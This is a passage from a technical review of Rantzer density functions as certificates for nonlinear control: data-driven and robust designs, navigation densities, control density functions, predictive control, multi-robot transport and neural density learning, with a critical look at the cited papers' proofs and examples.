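where the integral of ρ over a region is again the time that trajectories spend there, weighted by h. In Vaidya and Tellez-Castro (2022), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control using Linear Transfer Operators*, the system also has random noise that vanishes at the target, which adds a second-derivative term to the equation.

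They look for the cheapest policy that makes almost every initial state converge with probability one. If q(x) is the cost of being at x and ru² the cost of control, the total cost is

∫ (qρ + rψ²/ρ) dx.

This is convex in (ρ, ψ), and the equation linking ρ, ψ and h is linear. To keep the system out of a region, one can require the integral of ρ over that region to be zero.

The data consist of short transitions, each recording a state and where the system is a time Δt later. Vaidya and Tellez-Castro represent ρ and ψ as weighted sums of bell-shaped functions, with weights v and w. They fit one matrix to transitions with u = 0 and another to transitions with u = 1, so that each matrix advances the weights by Δt. The fit keeps densities non-negative and preserves their total. Subtracting the identity matrix and dividing by Δt gives the rates of change M₀ and M₁. Because the divergence is linear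 in the vector field, M₁ − M₀ isolates the effect of the control, and the equation for ρ becomes

−M₀v − (M₁ − M₀)w = m,

where m holds the weights of h.

Because ρ is infinite at the target, the computation excludes a small ball around it. Inside the ball, a linear controller with its own local density takes over, and the blending formula joins this controller to the policy used outside it.

Their final program approximates the control cost by dividing a quadratic function of w by κ, an upper bound on ρ. The printed version mistakenly lets the solver choose κ with no upper limit, so the solver can push the approximate cost toward zero by making κ arbitrarily large. The user has to set κ to a constant beforehand.

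The convergence results that Vaidya and Tellez-Castro cite for this kind of fit apply only as the numbers of samples and basis functions tend to infinity. With finite data, the method provides no error bound that would make its density a certificate.

### Designing from noisy measurements

With finite data, a guarantee is possible if the policy works for every system that could have produced the measurements. Zheng et al. and Huang et al. both take this approach. They assume that the polynomial terms that may appear in f and g are known but their coefficients are not, and that states, control inputs and rates of change can be measured with bounded errors. Each measurement narrows down the possible coefficients. For a fixed ρ and ψ, the divergence condition at any given state is linear in these coefficients, so all remaining systems can be checked at once.

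Zheng and colleagues design controllers for safety and allow disturbances both during data collection and afterwards. The possible coefficients and disturbances form a polytope, a region with flat faces. They use a duality theorem for linear inequalities to replace the condition over this polytope with a search for non-negative multipliers that depend only on the state. For a system with two state variables and quadratic polynomials, this reduces the largest Gram matrix from 969 rows to 10.

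Zheng and colleagues' first example adds a control input to the ẋ₂ equation of the damped oscillator that Rantzer and Prajna used for their safety theorem. The initial states fill a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, −3), and the unsafe states two discs of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). They used 80 measurements, with disturbances of up to 2 in each component, and searched for ρ and ψ of degree at most four. All 30 trajectories they plotted avoid the unsafe discs. When they designed a controller from the same data without allowing for later disturbances, some disturbed trajectories entered an unsafe disc. They also report a three-variable example with 80 measurements and disturbances of up to 1.

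The conditions they print, however, contradict each other. To keep u finite, they require

|ψ| ≤ −ρh,

where h is negative at safe states and non-negative at unsafe ones. This forces ρ ≥ 0 at every safe state and, by continuity, on the edge of the unsafe set. But they also require ρ < 0 on the unsafe set, including its edge.

Allowing ρ = 0 on the edge does not help. The bound then gives |u| ≤ |h| wherever ρ is positive, so the control goes to zero at the edge. The uncontrolled system would have to move away from the unsafe set there under any disturbance, which it does not do in the first example. Zheng and colleagues also mention control inputs above 10,000 near the curve ρ = 0 for the controller that ignores later disturbances, far more than this bound would allow. Their policies therefore cannot satisfy the printed conditions exactly, and the evidence that they are safe comes from the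 simulations.

Huang and colleagues design controllers for convergence. They assume a bound on the total squared noise in the data and no disturbances after the data are collected. The possible coefficients then form an ellipsoid, and the worst case of a linear inequality over an ellipsoid has an explicit formula. The size of the resulting sum-of-squares condition depends on the number of unknown coefficients, not the number of measurements.

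The policy for ẋ₂ = x₁² + u came from this method, and the solver never received the system's equations. It was an easy test, since three noise-free measurements of two rates of change give six equations for six unknown coefficients. A harder one is

ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁²,  ẋ₂ = u,

with four unknown coefficients and four measurements whose noise is at most 0.005. Huang and colleagues show that an earlier method based on Lyapunov functions fails here for natural choices of its polynomials. That method requires a matrix to be negative definite at every state other than the target, which is more than a Lyapunov function needs. The density method finds a policy of degree five, and a Lyapunov function of degree four then proves convergence from every initial state.

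Their largest example is an electric motor with three state variables, the angle x₁, the angular velocity x₂ and the current x₃:

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = x₃ − x₂³,  ẋ₃ = −x₂ − 0.5x₃ + u.

Five measurements with noise of at most 0.01 were enough to find a policy of degree five, and a Lyapunov function of degree six again covers every initial state. But the choice of b shows how much the method can depend on prior insight. They use

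b = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₂³)²,

which contains x₃ − x₂³, the motor's true angular acceleration, even though the method treats both of its coefficients as unknown.

### Systems that change with time

Tripathi and Karabacak (2026), in *Construction of Lyapunov density for nonautonomous dynamical systems on hypertorus*, compute densities for systems whose state variables are all angles and whose equations change with time. They write ρ = 1/v, where v combines sines and cosines of the angles with powers, sines and cosines of time. Multiplying the time-dependent divergence condition by v² gives

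−∂v/∂t − ∇v·F + v∇·F ≥ 0.

For a given F, this constraint is linear in v, so a semidefinite program can search for v. Further linear constraints make v zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

Their main example is a Kuramoto model, a standard model of oscillators that pull each other into step. Three oscillators stand in a row. The coupling between the first two is p = 1 + 0.5 sin t, and that between the last two is q = 2 + 0.3 cos t. The phase differences φ₁ and φ₂ between neighbours follow, with one sign corrected,

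φ̇₁ = −2p sin φ₁ + q sin φ₂,  φ̇₂ = p sin φ₁ − 2q sin φ₂.

Tripathi and Karabacak report that their program found a density, with a 45 × 45 Gram matrix, that would prove the oscillators synchronise from almost every initial state. All 100 random trajectories in their plot synchronise.

Such a density cannot exist, though. At φ₁ = π, φ₂ = 0 the system is at rest, and the divergence of F is 2p − 2q, which never rises above −0.83. The density there would have to keep growing at a relative rate of at least 0.83, but a function of this form repeats every 2π time units, so it cannot. As at the pendulum's upright position, ρ would have to be zero, and 1/v is never zero. With constant couplings, the rest states (π, 0) and (0, π) together permit a density of this form only if p = q. The oscillators may well synchronise, but a density of this form cannot prove it.

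The obstacle does not arise in another of their examples,

θ̇ = −ξ₁ sin θ + ξ₂ sin t sin θ + cos t sin 2θ,

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are uncertain and may vary with time. Tripathi and Karabacak looked for a single density that works at all four corners of a rectangle of parameter values. By linearity in F, it then works for all values inside the rectangle, however they vary. The largest rectangle they found allows ξ₁ between 0.8 and 4.07 and ξ₂ between 0.18 and 1.

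Their program certifies systems but doesn't design controllers. If F contained an unknown policy u, the condition on v would contain products of v with u and its derivatives, so the search would no longer be convex. The form ρ = a/bᵅ avoids this by fixing the denominator and searching over the numerators.

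## Can a density function be written down instead of computed?

The polynomial searches in the previous section need a good guess for the density's denominator, and they become expensive as the number of state variables grows. Zheng, Narayanan and Vaidya (2023), in *Safe Navigation using Density Functions*, avoid the search altogether for robots that move among obstacles. (This is Andrew Zheng, not the Zheng of the data-driven designs above.) They write the density as a formula,

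ρ = Ψ/Dᵅ,

where D = |x|² measures the distance to a target at the origin, Ψ drops to almost nothing on the obstacles, and α > 0 sets how sharply the density rises towards the target.

Ψ has one factor for each obstacle. For a disc of radius r₁, choose a larger sensing radius r₂, inside which the robot starts to react. At distance d from the centre of the disc, let

τ = (d² − r₁²)/(r₂² − r₁²),

which rises from 0 at the edge of the disc to 1 at the sensing radius. Between the two, the bump function is

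Φ = e^(−1/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−1/(1−τ))),

with Φ = 0 inside the disc and Φ = 1 beyond the sensing radius. All derivatives of Φ vanish at both ends, so the pieces join smoothly. With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3, for example, Φ is 0.40 at d = 2.5. Other shapes work in the same way, with d² − r₁² replaced by any function that is negative inside the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues then add a small constant θ > 0 and use Ψ = Φ + θ, so their density is small on the obstacles but not zero.

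The robot is a single integrator, ẋ = u, meaning a point whose velocity the policy can set freely. The policy is u = ∇ρ, so the robot moves in the direction in which the density ρ increases fastest.

### Free space

Since ρ∇ρ is half the gradient of ρ², the production is half the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives) of ρ²:

∇·(ρ∇ρ) = ½∇²(ρ²).

Without obstacles, ρ² = |x|⁻⁴ᵅ. In n dimensions the Laplacian of |x|ᵖ is p(p + n − 2)|x|ᵖ⁻², which gives

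∇·(ρ∇ρ) = 2α(4α + 2 − n)|x|⁻⁴ᵅ⁻².

This is positive exactly when 4α > n − 2. Rantzer's integral condition leads to the same inequality, because ρ|F|/|x| is also proportional to |x|⁻⁴ᵅ⁻². In the plane any positive α works, but in ten dimensions α must exceed 2. The robot heads straight for the target for every positive α, so a value too small for the inequality only makes this proof fail.

A large α makes the robot slow when it is far from the target, because the density is almost flat there. The robot needs R²ᵅ⁺²/(4α(α + 1)) time units to arrive from distance R. For R = 10, that is 1,250 units with α = 1 and more than eight billion with α = 5. Near the target the gradient is very large, so Zheng and colleagues cap the speed and switch smoothly to u = −x in a small ball around the target. An engineer can also rescale the speed everywhere, which leaves the paths unchanged.

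### What obstacles add

The convergence theorem assumes that some policy solves the navigation problem and that the initial set, the target and the obstacles are a positive distance apart. It also assumes that the obstacles have finite volume, that θ is small relative to that volume, and that D and Ψ have bounded derivatives. Finally, it assumes that |∂D/∂xⱼ| is at least a fixed multiple of |x| for every coordinate j, which is false for D = |x|² wherever xⱼ = 0. This error is harmless because the argument uses only the fact that the squares of these derivatives add up to 4|x|².

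Obstacles cause a more serious difficulty. With L = log ρ, the production becomes

∇·(ρ∇ρ) = ρ²(∇²L + 2|∇L|²).

On the side of an obstacle away from the target, the density rises both towards the target and away from the obstacle. At one point the two slopes cancel. The robot rests there, and because ∇L is zero, only the ∇²L term can make the production positive.

Zheng and colleagues' first example has a disc of radius 2 around the origin, a sensing radius of 3 and a target at (4, −3). For θ = 0 and α = 1, the rest state is a saddle 2.87 from the centre of the disc. Small deviations from it shrink along the line through the target and grow sideways. They shrink about 150 times as fast as they grow, so the flow contracts volume there and the production is negative. For a disc in the plane with this bump function, the production at the saddle is negative for every α and every sensing radius.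 A density for this closed-loop system would have to be zero at the saddle, as at the pendulum's upright position, but Ψ/Dᵅ is not zero there.

The constant θ is supposed to solve this problem. It keeps Ψ away from zero, so the terms in the production that grow like α² eventually dominate, and Zheng and colleagues choose α of order 1/θ. In the example with θ = 0.1, however, the production at the saddle stays negative up to about α = 22.5, and above about 22.7 the saddle disappears because the pull of the target exceeds the push of the obstacle all along the line. For large α the policy therefore satisfies the divergence condition but is unsafe, because a robot that starts directly behind the disc, or close enough to that line, drives straight into the disc.

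The proof of avoidance does not account for this because it takes a limit over different controllers. It bounds the average time that trajectories spend inside an obstacle by a quantity that shrinks with θ, and the time is then taken to be zero. But each θ gives a different density and policy, and θ is positive for all of them. The safety theorem for densities, which requires ρ ≤ 0 on the unsafe set, does not apply either.

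Zheng and colleagues report that values of α between 1 and 10 work in practice, and there is a simpler reason why they should. Along u = ∇ρ the density changes at the rate |∇ρ|², so it never decreases. If θ = 0, a robot that starts anywhere outside the obstacles has ρ > 0 and can never reach an obstacle, where ρ = 0. If θ > 0, the same argument proves safety only for robots whose initial density exceeds the largest value of ρ on any obstacle. For a single disc and θ = 0, the saddle is the only unwanted rest state, and the robot reaches the target from everywhere except the half-line behind the disc. These arguments use ρ as a barrier function and −ρ as a Lyapunov-like function, and they do not use the divergence.

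With several obstacles or complicated ones, a robot that climbs ρ can get stuck, because it stops at any local peak. Positive production would rule out such peaks, since a function with a positive Laplacian has none, but the values of α used in practice do not guarantee positive production. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, robots start inside a C-shaped obstacle with the target outside. Some stay trapped when the sensing region is small, but all get out when it covers the whole C. Navigation functions, an older kind of potential designed to have a single minimum at the target, also left robots trapped at both settings tested, although their guarantee covers only worlds with spherical obstacles.

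Moving obstacles add a time derivative to the production. *Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments using Density Functions* (Narayanan, Moyalan and Vaidya, 2024) lets either the obstacles or the target move and states guarantees for single integrators. The convergence criterion it starts from requires the integral of the density over all states and times to be finite. But its bump function also never falls below a positive θ, so the density does not fade with time and the integral is infinite. Masubuchi and Kikuchi proved that a finite integral over states is enough for periodic motion. A robot also cannot escape an obstacle that moves faster than the density's gradient can move the robot. In the paper's simulations, car-like robots and a two-link arm avoid collisions by using extra controllers to follow the point robot's motion.

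### Control density functions

Most systems move by themselves, and their inputs can push them only in some directions. Moyalan, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Controller for Safe Navigation using Control Density Function*, keep the formula for ρ, now with θ = 0, and look for a policy u that makes it a certificate for ẋ = f + gu. The policy must satisfy two inequalities:

- ∇·(ρ(f + gu)) ≥ 0 at almost every state outside a small ball around the target,
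- ∇·(ρ(f + gu)) ≥ λ > 0 on the initial set.

A density for which this is possible is called a control density function (CDF). The first inequality allows regions that produce no substance, and the second requires the initial states to produce some. This substance cannot pass through the obstacles, where the density is zero, or accumulate outside the ball, where the density is finite, so it must flow into the ball.

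A trajectory can still escape to infinity, and the theorem lacks the integral condition that would prevent this. Take ẋ = x + u in the plane, with no obstacles and α = ½, so that ρ = 1/|x|. With u = 0, the production is 1/|x|, which is positive everywhere and has a positive minimum on any bounded initial set. This control satisfies both inequalities, but every trajectory moves away from the target. A larger α excludes this case. For systems whose speed grows in proportion to |x|, the integral condition requires 2α > n.

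With ρ fixed, the inequalities are linear in the policy. Moyalan and colleagues therefore propose solving a small quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, at each state the system visits. The program returns either the smallest input that satisfies the inequalities or the one closest to a nominal controller's output. In the second case, the nominal controller can largely determine the input until an obstacle is near.

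### The missing derivative

For a system with inputs u₁, …, uₘ, the production is

∇·(ρf) + Σⱼ uⱼ∇·(ρgⱼ) + ρ Σⱼ ∇uⱼ·gⱼ.

The last term contains the rate at which the policy changes with the state. A program that runs at a single state can choose the input there, but it has no access to the policy's inputs at nearby states, which the rate also depends on.

Moyalan and colleagues split the inequality into two conditions. The first two terms must be at least βρ for some β > 0, and the sum in the last term must be smaller than β in magnitude. To estimate the derivative, the program also chooses inputs at n neighbouring points, each a small distance ε away along one coordinate axis, and takes differences, so it has m(n + 1) unknowns. Their extended version places the neighbours along the directions in which the inputs act and has only 2m + 1 unknowns.

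When the system later arrives near one of the neighbouring points, it solves a new program, and the new input may differ from the one computed for that point earlier. The derivative in the constraint is therefore not the derivative of the policy that the system follows. The split can also make a solvable problem unsolvable. For ẋ = u, the first part is ∇ρ·u ≥ βρ, which no input can satisfy at the saddle behind an obstacle, where ∇ρ = 0 and ρ > 0. The required input grows without bound as the system approaches the saddle.

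The extended version includes a theorem that the program's solution is a continuously differentiable function of the state, except on a set of zero volume. The proof treats the derivative operators in the constraint as if they were ordinary numbers, so it does not cover the case where the constraint contains the policy's derivative. Moyalan and colleagues have proved that a policy reaches the target safely from almost every initial state if it satisfies the exact inequalities and an integral condition, but they have not proved that their program produces such a policy.

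The evidence for the program itself comes from simulations. In the first paper, it steers a Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a nonlinear spring, around a disc of radius 0.5 with inputs of at most 2. The second example is the Dubins car, which moves forwards and turns. The program treats the car as a point that can move in any direction, and a separate controller turns the car to match, so even an exact density inequality would apply to the point and not the car. The extended version uses the same reduction for a bicycle model with five state variables.

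It also compares the program with a control barrier function combined with a Lyapunov function. A point robot must travel from (−5, 0) to (5, 0) around a disc of radius 1. As the sensing radius increases from 2 to 3 to 4, the density-based paths widen in fairly even steps. As the barrier gain increases from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, the clearance drops sharply at the first increase. The sensing radius is therefore a convenient setting, since an engineer can read it off a map. The comparison does not show that one method is safer, because either can produce wide or narrow detours.

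### Disturbances and uncertain positions

Moyalan and colleagues' robustness theorem covers an unknown disturbance δ(x, t) with |δ| ≤ c₁ and |∇·δ| ≤ c₂. The policy must produce at least γρ everywhere, and at least λ + γρ on the initial set, where

γ = c₂ + αc₁c_D + c₁c_Ψ.

The constants c_D and c_Ψ bound the relative slopes of the density's two parts, |∇D|/D ≤ c_D and |∇Ψ| ≤ c_Ψ Ψ. The proof expands ∇·(ρδ) and shows that its magnitude is at most γρ, so the disturbance cannot make the total production negative.

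But the bound on Ψ contradicts the construction. If |∇Ψ| ≤ c_ΨΨ, then Ψ can shrink by at most a fixed factor over any given distance, and it can never reach zero at the edge of an obstacle. For the bump function, the ratio |∇Ψ|/Ψ grows without limit near the edge. Adding θ would keep it finite, but then the density would be positive on the obstacle and the proof of safety would fail. A small change repairs the theorem. Instead of γρ, one can require a production of at least

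c₂ρ + c₁|∇ρ|,

which covers the disturbance directly and goes to zero at the edge.

A robot may also know its own position only to within a distance β. Moyalan and colleagues then sample possible states and impose the inequality at each sample. A result from sampling-based optimisation gives the number of samples needed for the inequality to hold, with a chosen confidence, at all but a fraction ε of the possible states. For two inputs, ε = 5% and 99.9% confidence, that number is 576. The bicycle simulation uses 20, which at 90% confidence guarantees only that the inequality fails at no more than about 60% of the possible states. The simulated bicycle does behave more cautiously, driving around a pair of obstacles instead of between them when the uncertainty is 0.5.

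In the most demanding simulation, a car has to stay in its lane at 24 metres per second. In ten runs, each with a different constant side force (up to 800 newtons) and turning moment (up to 400 newton-metres), the car stayed within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre and returned to it. This controller also uses the approximated derivative, so the robustness theorem does not cover these runs.

### Planning several steps ahead

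A controller that looks only at the present state may react to an obstacle late. Model predictive control plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first one and then plans again. Narayanan, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Critical Model Predictive Control Using Discrete-Time Control Density Functions*, add a density constraint to every step of the plan:

ρ(next state) − ρ(x) + δT·(∇·f)ρ(x) ≥ 0,

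where δT is the length of a step and f now includes the effect of the input. They compute ∇·f with the input held fixed, so the troublesome derivative of the policy disappears.

Dropping the policy's derivative changes what the constraint can prove. Suppose a point moves on a line with ẋ = u, the target at 0 and ρ = 1/x². From any start beyond 1, the policy u = −(x − 1) takes the point to x = 1, short of the target. The density rises all the way, so the fixed-input constraint holds at every step. The true production, which includes the policy's derivative, is (x − 2)/x³. This is negative between 1 and 2, so the policy violates the exact condition there.

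Narayanan and colleagues' comparison uses a unicycle model with acceleration and turning rate as inputs. With these inputs held fixed, ∇·f is zero, so the constraint requires only that the density not fall from one step to the next. This is a barrier condition with gain zero. As long as the program has a solution, the condition keeps the planned states out of the obstacle at the sampled times, but it does not force the robot to move.

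The unicycle had to drive 10 metres past a disc of radius 1, planning ten steps ahead at ten steps per second. With sensing radii of 2, 3 and 4, its smallest distances from the obstacle were 0.85, 1.17 and 1.47 metres. The baseline used a barrier function that could fall by a fraction γ at each step, and its smallest distances were 0.72, 0.33 and 0.11 metres for γ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both methods needed about 8 milliseconds per plan. A smaller γ makes the barrier more cautious, so the differences in distance reflect the choice of settings as much as the choice of method.

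The second system is an underwater vehicle with eight state variables that has to pass two rings, a cylinder and a sphere. It kept 8.31 metres from the sphere with the density constraint (sensing radius 10, α = 0.1) and 2.22 metres with a barrier constraint (γ = 0.1). In eight dimensions, this density falls off so slowly that even satisfying the exact inequality would not rule out escape. Other parts of the formulation also push the vehicle towards the target, since the planner's objective penalises distance from it and each plan must end there. Narayanan and colleagues do not prove stability or that the planner can always find a next plan, and leave both questions to later work. The density inequality also remains unproved for both of their closed-loop systems.

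### Robots that push a box

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaborative Transport Using Density Functions* (Sahoo, Narayanan and Vaidya, 2026) applies the method to teams of four-legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one task, two robots push a box 1.2 metres wide through a gap of 1.9 metres. In another, three robots push a heavier T-shaped object through a gap of 2.5 metres. The robots can push but not pull, so the same forces that move the object also turn it.

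The controller has two levels. A central planner chooses the pushing forces 20 times per second, using a density whose target is the object's desired position and orientation. Each robot then plans its own steps 100 times per second, using a density whose target is its moving contact point and whose obstacles include its teammates. In the team of three, each robot's constraint covers only the nearest teammate. The central planner's objective function includes the forces and their changes but not the distance to the goal, so Sahoo and colleagues rely on the density constraint to bring the object to the goal.

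Their constraint measures the change in volume exactly for one step:

ρ(x⁺)·|det DF_u(x)| − ρ(x) ≥ 0,

where x⁺ = F_u(x) is the next state under input u and the determinant is the factor by which the step changes a small volume. A theorem shows that this follows from the continuous divergence condition if the time step is small enough. A certificate would need the opposite direction, from the constraint to safe arrival, and the theorem does not provide it. It also gives no figure for "small enough", while the central planner's steps last 0.05 seconds.

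The derivative is still missing even though, as Sahoo and colleagues note, the input is fixed only within each step and the planner imposes the constraint again at every new state. The point that stops at x = 1 shows this, because neighbouring states receive different inputs and these differences change the volume of a patch. The central planner may also violate the constraint through a penalised slack variable. So Sahoo and colleagues did not prove the density inequality for the simulated robots, and the planner did not strictly enforce even the one-step version of it.

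Sahoo and colleagues ran ten trials per task, shifting the initial position by up to 5 centimetres and the orientation by up to 3 degrees. One baseline replaced the density constraints with barrier constraints. The other followed a path from RRT*, a planner that grows a tree of random collision-free paths.

| Task | Controller | Successes | Time (s) | Smallest clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
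| Box, two robots | Density | 10 of 10 | 38.6 ± 0.8 | 0.006 ± 0.009 |
| | Barrier | 5 of 10 | 48.0 ± 0.7 | 0.000 ± 0.002 |
| | RRT* path | 0 of 10 | – | −0.001 ± 0.000 |
| T-shape, three robots | Density | 10 of 10 | 28.5 ± 1.0 | 0.040 ± 0.017 |
| | Barrier | 10 of 10 | 31.1 ± 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.022 |
| | RRT* path | 0 of 10 | – | −0.001 ± 0.000 |

On average, the density controller was about 20% faster than the barrier controller with the box and 8% faster with the T-shape. Sahoo and colleagues report 22.5% and 6.3%, from single runs without random shifts. The density controller had clearly higher success rates with the box, but they tested the barrier controller only at γ = 0.7, the least cautious setting in the unicycle comparison. With the T-shape, the barrier controller kept slightly more clearance.

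The box's clearance averages 6 millimetres with a spread of 9, so it doesn't show that the box stayed clear of the obstacles in every trial. The planners were fast enough for their update rates, with each central plan taking about 16 of the 50 milliseconds available. That figure covers 449 successful plans, but a 38.5-second run needs about 770. If the planner failed at the remaining steps, no new plan satisfied the density constraint there.

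## How is a density certificate learned with a neural network?

A neural network can learn a density's shape, whereas polynomial searches fix the denominator in advance and navigation formulas fix the whole shape. Chaudhary and colleagues presented Neural Control Density Functions (NCDFs) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They train one network for ρ and another for ψ = ρu, and the policy is u = ψ/ρ.

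Neural densities in Rantzer's sense are still rare. Recent work by Huang and colleagues and Narayanan and colleagues uses polynomials and formulas instead.

### Making the integral finite

Neural Lyapunov methods usually train one network as the certificate and another as the policy. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that this approach does not carry over directly to densities because of Rantzer's integral condition, which requires the integral of ρ|F|/|x| over all states with |x| ≥ 1 to be finite. An ordinary network is not guaranteed to satisfy this condition.

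For F(x) = −x in the plane, |F|/|x| is 1, so the density has to fall off faster than roughly 1/|x|². But the output of a network with tanh activations approaches a constant in almost every direction away from the origin. If that constant is positive, the integral is infinite. More training doesn't help, because the samples come from a bounded region and whether the integral is finite depends on the density outside it.

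Chaudhary and colleagues build the decay into the density. Their parameterisation combines an exponential with a learned function a(x), and they prove that the integral condition holds if a is Lipschitz. Two simple forms show why this can work:

ρ = a(x)e^(−k|x|²)  and  ρ = e^(a(x) − k|x|²),  with k > 0.

A Lipschitz function grows at most in proportion to |x|, so the squared term in the exponent dominates in both cases. The integral is therefore finite for any closed-loop system whose speed grows no faster than some power of |x|. Networks with tanh or rectified linear units are Lipschitz, so the weights need no extra constraint. The second form is positive everywhere, while the first is positive only where a is positive.

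There is a price to pay at the target, where both forms stay finite. At a target where volume contracts, the production is ρ∇·F, which is negative for every finite positive ρ. For F(x) = −x in n dimensions and ρ = e^(−k|x|²), for example,

∇·(ρF) = ρ(2k|x|² − n),

so the divergence condition fails within a distance of √(n/2k) from the target. Any such density has to leave out a neighbourhood of the target, where a different argument must prove convergence.

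In the plane, k = 25 shrinks the excluded ball to a radius of 0.2. But the density at distance 4 is then e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Dividing the condition by ρ avoids this problem:

∇(log ρ)·F + ∇·F > 0.

### Why the second network represents ψ

The divergence condition is linear in the pair (ρ, ψ), so the polynomial search is convex. This linearity doesn't help with training, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes stability conditions that involve neural networks as inherently non-convex, so semidefinite and sum-of-squares programming cannot handle them. The linearity helps only after training, when an engineer can add two trained pairs to get a third.

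The network for ψ must also decay at large distances. The integral condition applies to the whole flow ρf + gψ, so a ψ that levels off at a constant can make the integral infinite even if ρ decays quickly. The control input ψ/ρ also grows like e^(k|x|²) if ψ levels off while ρ falls like e^(−k|x|²). Giving both functions the same exponential factor prevents both problems.

### Training against counterexamples

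The main baseline for NCDFs, *Neural Lyapunov Control*, uses a similar training loop. It starts with random weights for V and a linear controller that is optimal for the system's linear approximation near the target. At each sampled state, the loss adds up the violations of the two Lyapunov conditions,

max(0, −V) + max(0, ∇V·F),

and a further term, V(0)², pushes V to zero at the target.

Chaudhary and colleagues' loss covers positivity and the divergence condition, and they leave the integral condition to the parameterisation. The direct counterpart of the Lyapunov loss would be

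max(0, −ρ) + max(0, −∇·(ρf + gψ)).

Its second term contains the derivatives of both networks with respect to the state, whereas the Lyapunov loss contains only those of V. Both the policy and the certificate therefore have to be smooth. If the density decays exponentially, this loss gives almost no weight to violations far from the target, which is another reason to divide the divergence by ρ.

A falsifier then searches for violations that the samples missed. Both methods use dReal, a solver for logical formulas over real numbers. *Neural Lyapunov Control* uses it to search a bounded region, excluding a small ball around the target, for a state where V ≤ 0 or ∇V·F ≥ 0. The corresponding search for a density looks for a state where ρ ≤ 0 or ∇·(ρf + gψ) ≤ 0.

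The solver, dReal, works with a small numerical tolerance. If it reports that no state violates the conditions, then none does. If it returns a state, that state may only come within the tolerance of violating them. Such a false alarm is harmless, since the learner adds the state to its training samples and continues. The loop ends when dReal finds no violating state, but this is not guaranteed to happen.

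### The system with four rest states

Chaudhary and colleagues introduce their method with a system that has four rest states. *Neural Lyapunov Control* fails on this system, while an NCDF produces a working controller.

The failure occurs because no V can strictly decrease at a second rest state, so dReal can return that state as a counterexample every time. Retraining V alone cannot remove the counterexample. The engineer would have to change the policy to eliminate the second rest state or choose a smaller region that excludes it. A density can pass its own test at that state if the flow expands volume there.

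At a rest state where volume contracts, ρ would have to be zero. Chaudhary and colleagues require ρ > 0, so their density cannot certify a system with such a state. They also train the policy, which helps because it affects ∇·F. For the pendulum with friction, ∇·F = −1 + ∂π/∂ω, so at every unwanted rest state the torque must increase with the angular velocity at a rate greater than 1. This means that when the pendulum starts to move, the motor must push it along harder than friction holds it back.

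Rantzer's own example with four rest states, here with a control input added to the second equation, shows how much a policy can contribute:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂²,  ẋ₂ = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + u.

With u = 0, the divergence of F is 4x₁ − 8, which is zero at the rest state (2, 0), so the production there is zero for every ρ. The production can be non-negative all around this point only if log ρ has slopes there of exactly −2 in the x₁ direction and 0 in the x₂ direction. The density |x|⁻⁴ has these slopes, but a trained network will match them only approximately, so the production will be negative on one side of the point.

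The policy u = x₂ removes this difficulty. The system still has four rest states, now at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2.5, ±1.12), but volume expands at all of them except the target. With ρ = |x|⁻⁴ the production becomes

(|x|² + 12x₂²)/|x|⁶,

which is positive everywhere outside the origin. On any bounded region that excludes a ball around the target, a network can now approximate ρ and its slopes with small errors and still satisfy the condition.

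### When is a superlevel set invariant?

The sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function trap trajectories, so they give an estimate of the region of attraction with almost no extra work. Chaudhary and colleagues prove a similar result for densities. Under what they call "mild assumptions", the superlevel sets {ρ ≥ c} lie inside the almost-everywhere region of attraction, where all initial states converge except for a set of zero volume.

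The result depends heavily on those assumptions. At the edge of a superlevel set, where ρ = c, the growth identity gives

∇ρ·F = ∇·(ρF) − c∇·F.

The set is invariant, meaning no trajectory leaves it, if the production is greater than c∇·F everywhere on its edge. The divergence condition guarantees this where volume doesn't expand, but invariance needs a separate check where it does. Those expanding regions are also where a density can certify things that the Lyapunov function 1/ρ cannot.

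In the example with u = x₂, the superlevel sets of |x|⁻⁴ are discs around the origin. Discs of radius up to 2 are invariant, but some trajectories leave larger discs through the right side. Almost all of these trajectories still converge, because |x|⁻⁴ satisfies the divergence and integral conditions on the entire plane. A trained density rarely has such a global proof, since dReal searches only a bounded region.

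A trajectory that leaves the checked region may never come back. In Rantzer's system F(x) = x³ − x on the line, with ρ = 1/x², the production is positive, but trajectories that start more than 1 from the target escape. The superlevel set {ρ ≥ ¼} is the interval [−2, 2], which contains many of these starting points. At x = 2 the production is 1.25, below the 2.75 that invariance requires.

On the whole line, the integral condition rules this density out. But if dReal checks only the interval from −3 to 3, one can change ρ outside that interval so that it decays like e^(−x²), which makes the integral finite without affecting anything dReal has checked. The exponential parameterisation therefore cannot exclude this kind of failure.

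A correct theorem for a bounded region needs an assumption that keeps trajectories inside. One possibility is to require

∇ρ·F > 0 wherever ρ = c,

which dReal can check as one more formula. For the system on the line, this leaves only superlevel sets that lie between −1 and 1, the true region of attraction. The argument behind reach-avoid certificates then shows that almost every trajectory in the set reaches the excluded ball around the target.

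### Does blending enlarge the region?

Blending adds the densities and weights each policy by its own density. Chaudhary and colleagues present their result as the first guarantee that the blended controller's region of attraction contains the union of the original regions. Half of the argument is that each original superlevel set lies inside that of the sum at the same level. This holds because all densities are positive, so ρ₁(x) ≥ c implies ρ₁(x) + ρ₂(x) ≥ c.

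The other half is to show that trajectories in the larger set converge, which again depends on invariance. The blended system does not inherit invariance from the originals, because the rate of change of ρ₁ + ρ₂ includes cross terms that neither original proof covers, such as the rate at which ρ₁ changes under the second policy.

For a concrete case, let ẋ = u and consider two policies and their densities:

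- u₁ = −x/4 with ρ₁ = 4/x²,
- u₂ = x³ − x with ρ₂ = 1/x².

Both pairs satisfy the divergence condition everywhere outside the target. At level 1, their superlevel sets are the intervals from −2 to 2 and from −1 to 1, and no trajectory leaves either interval under its own policy. The blended policy is

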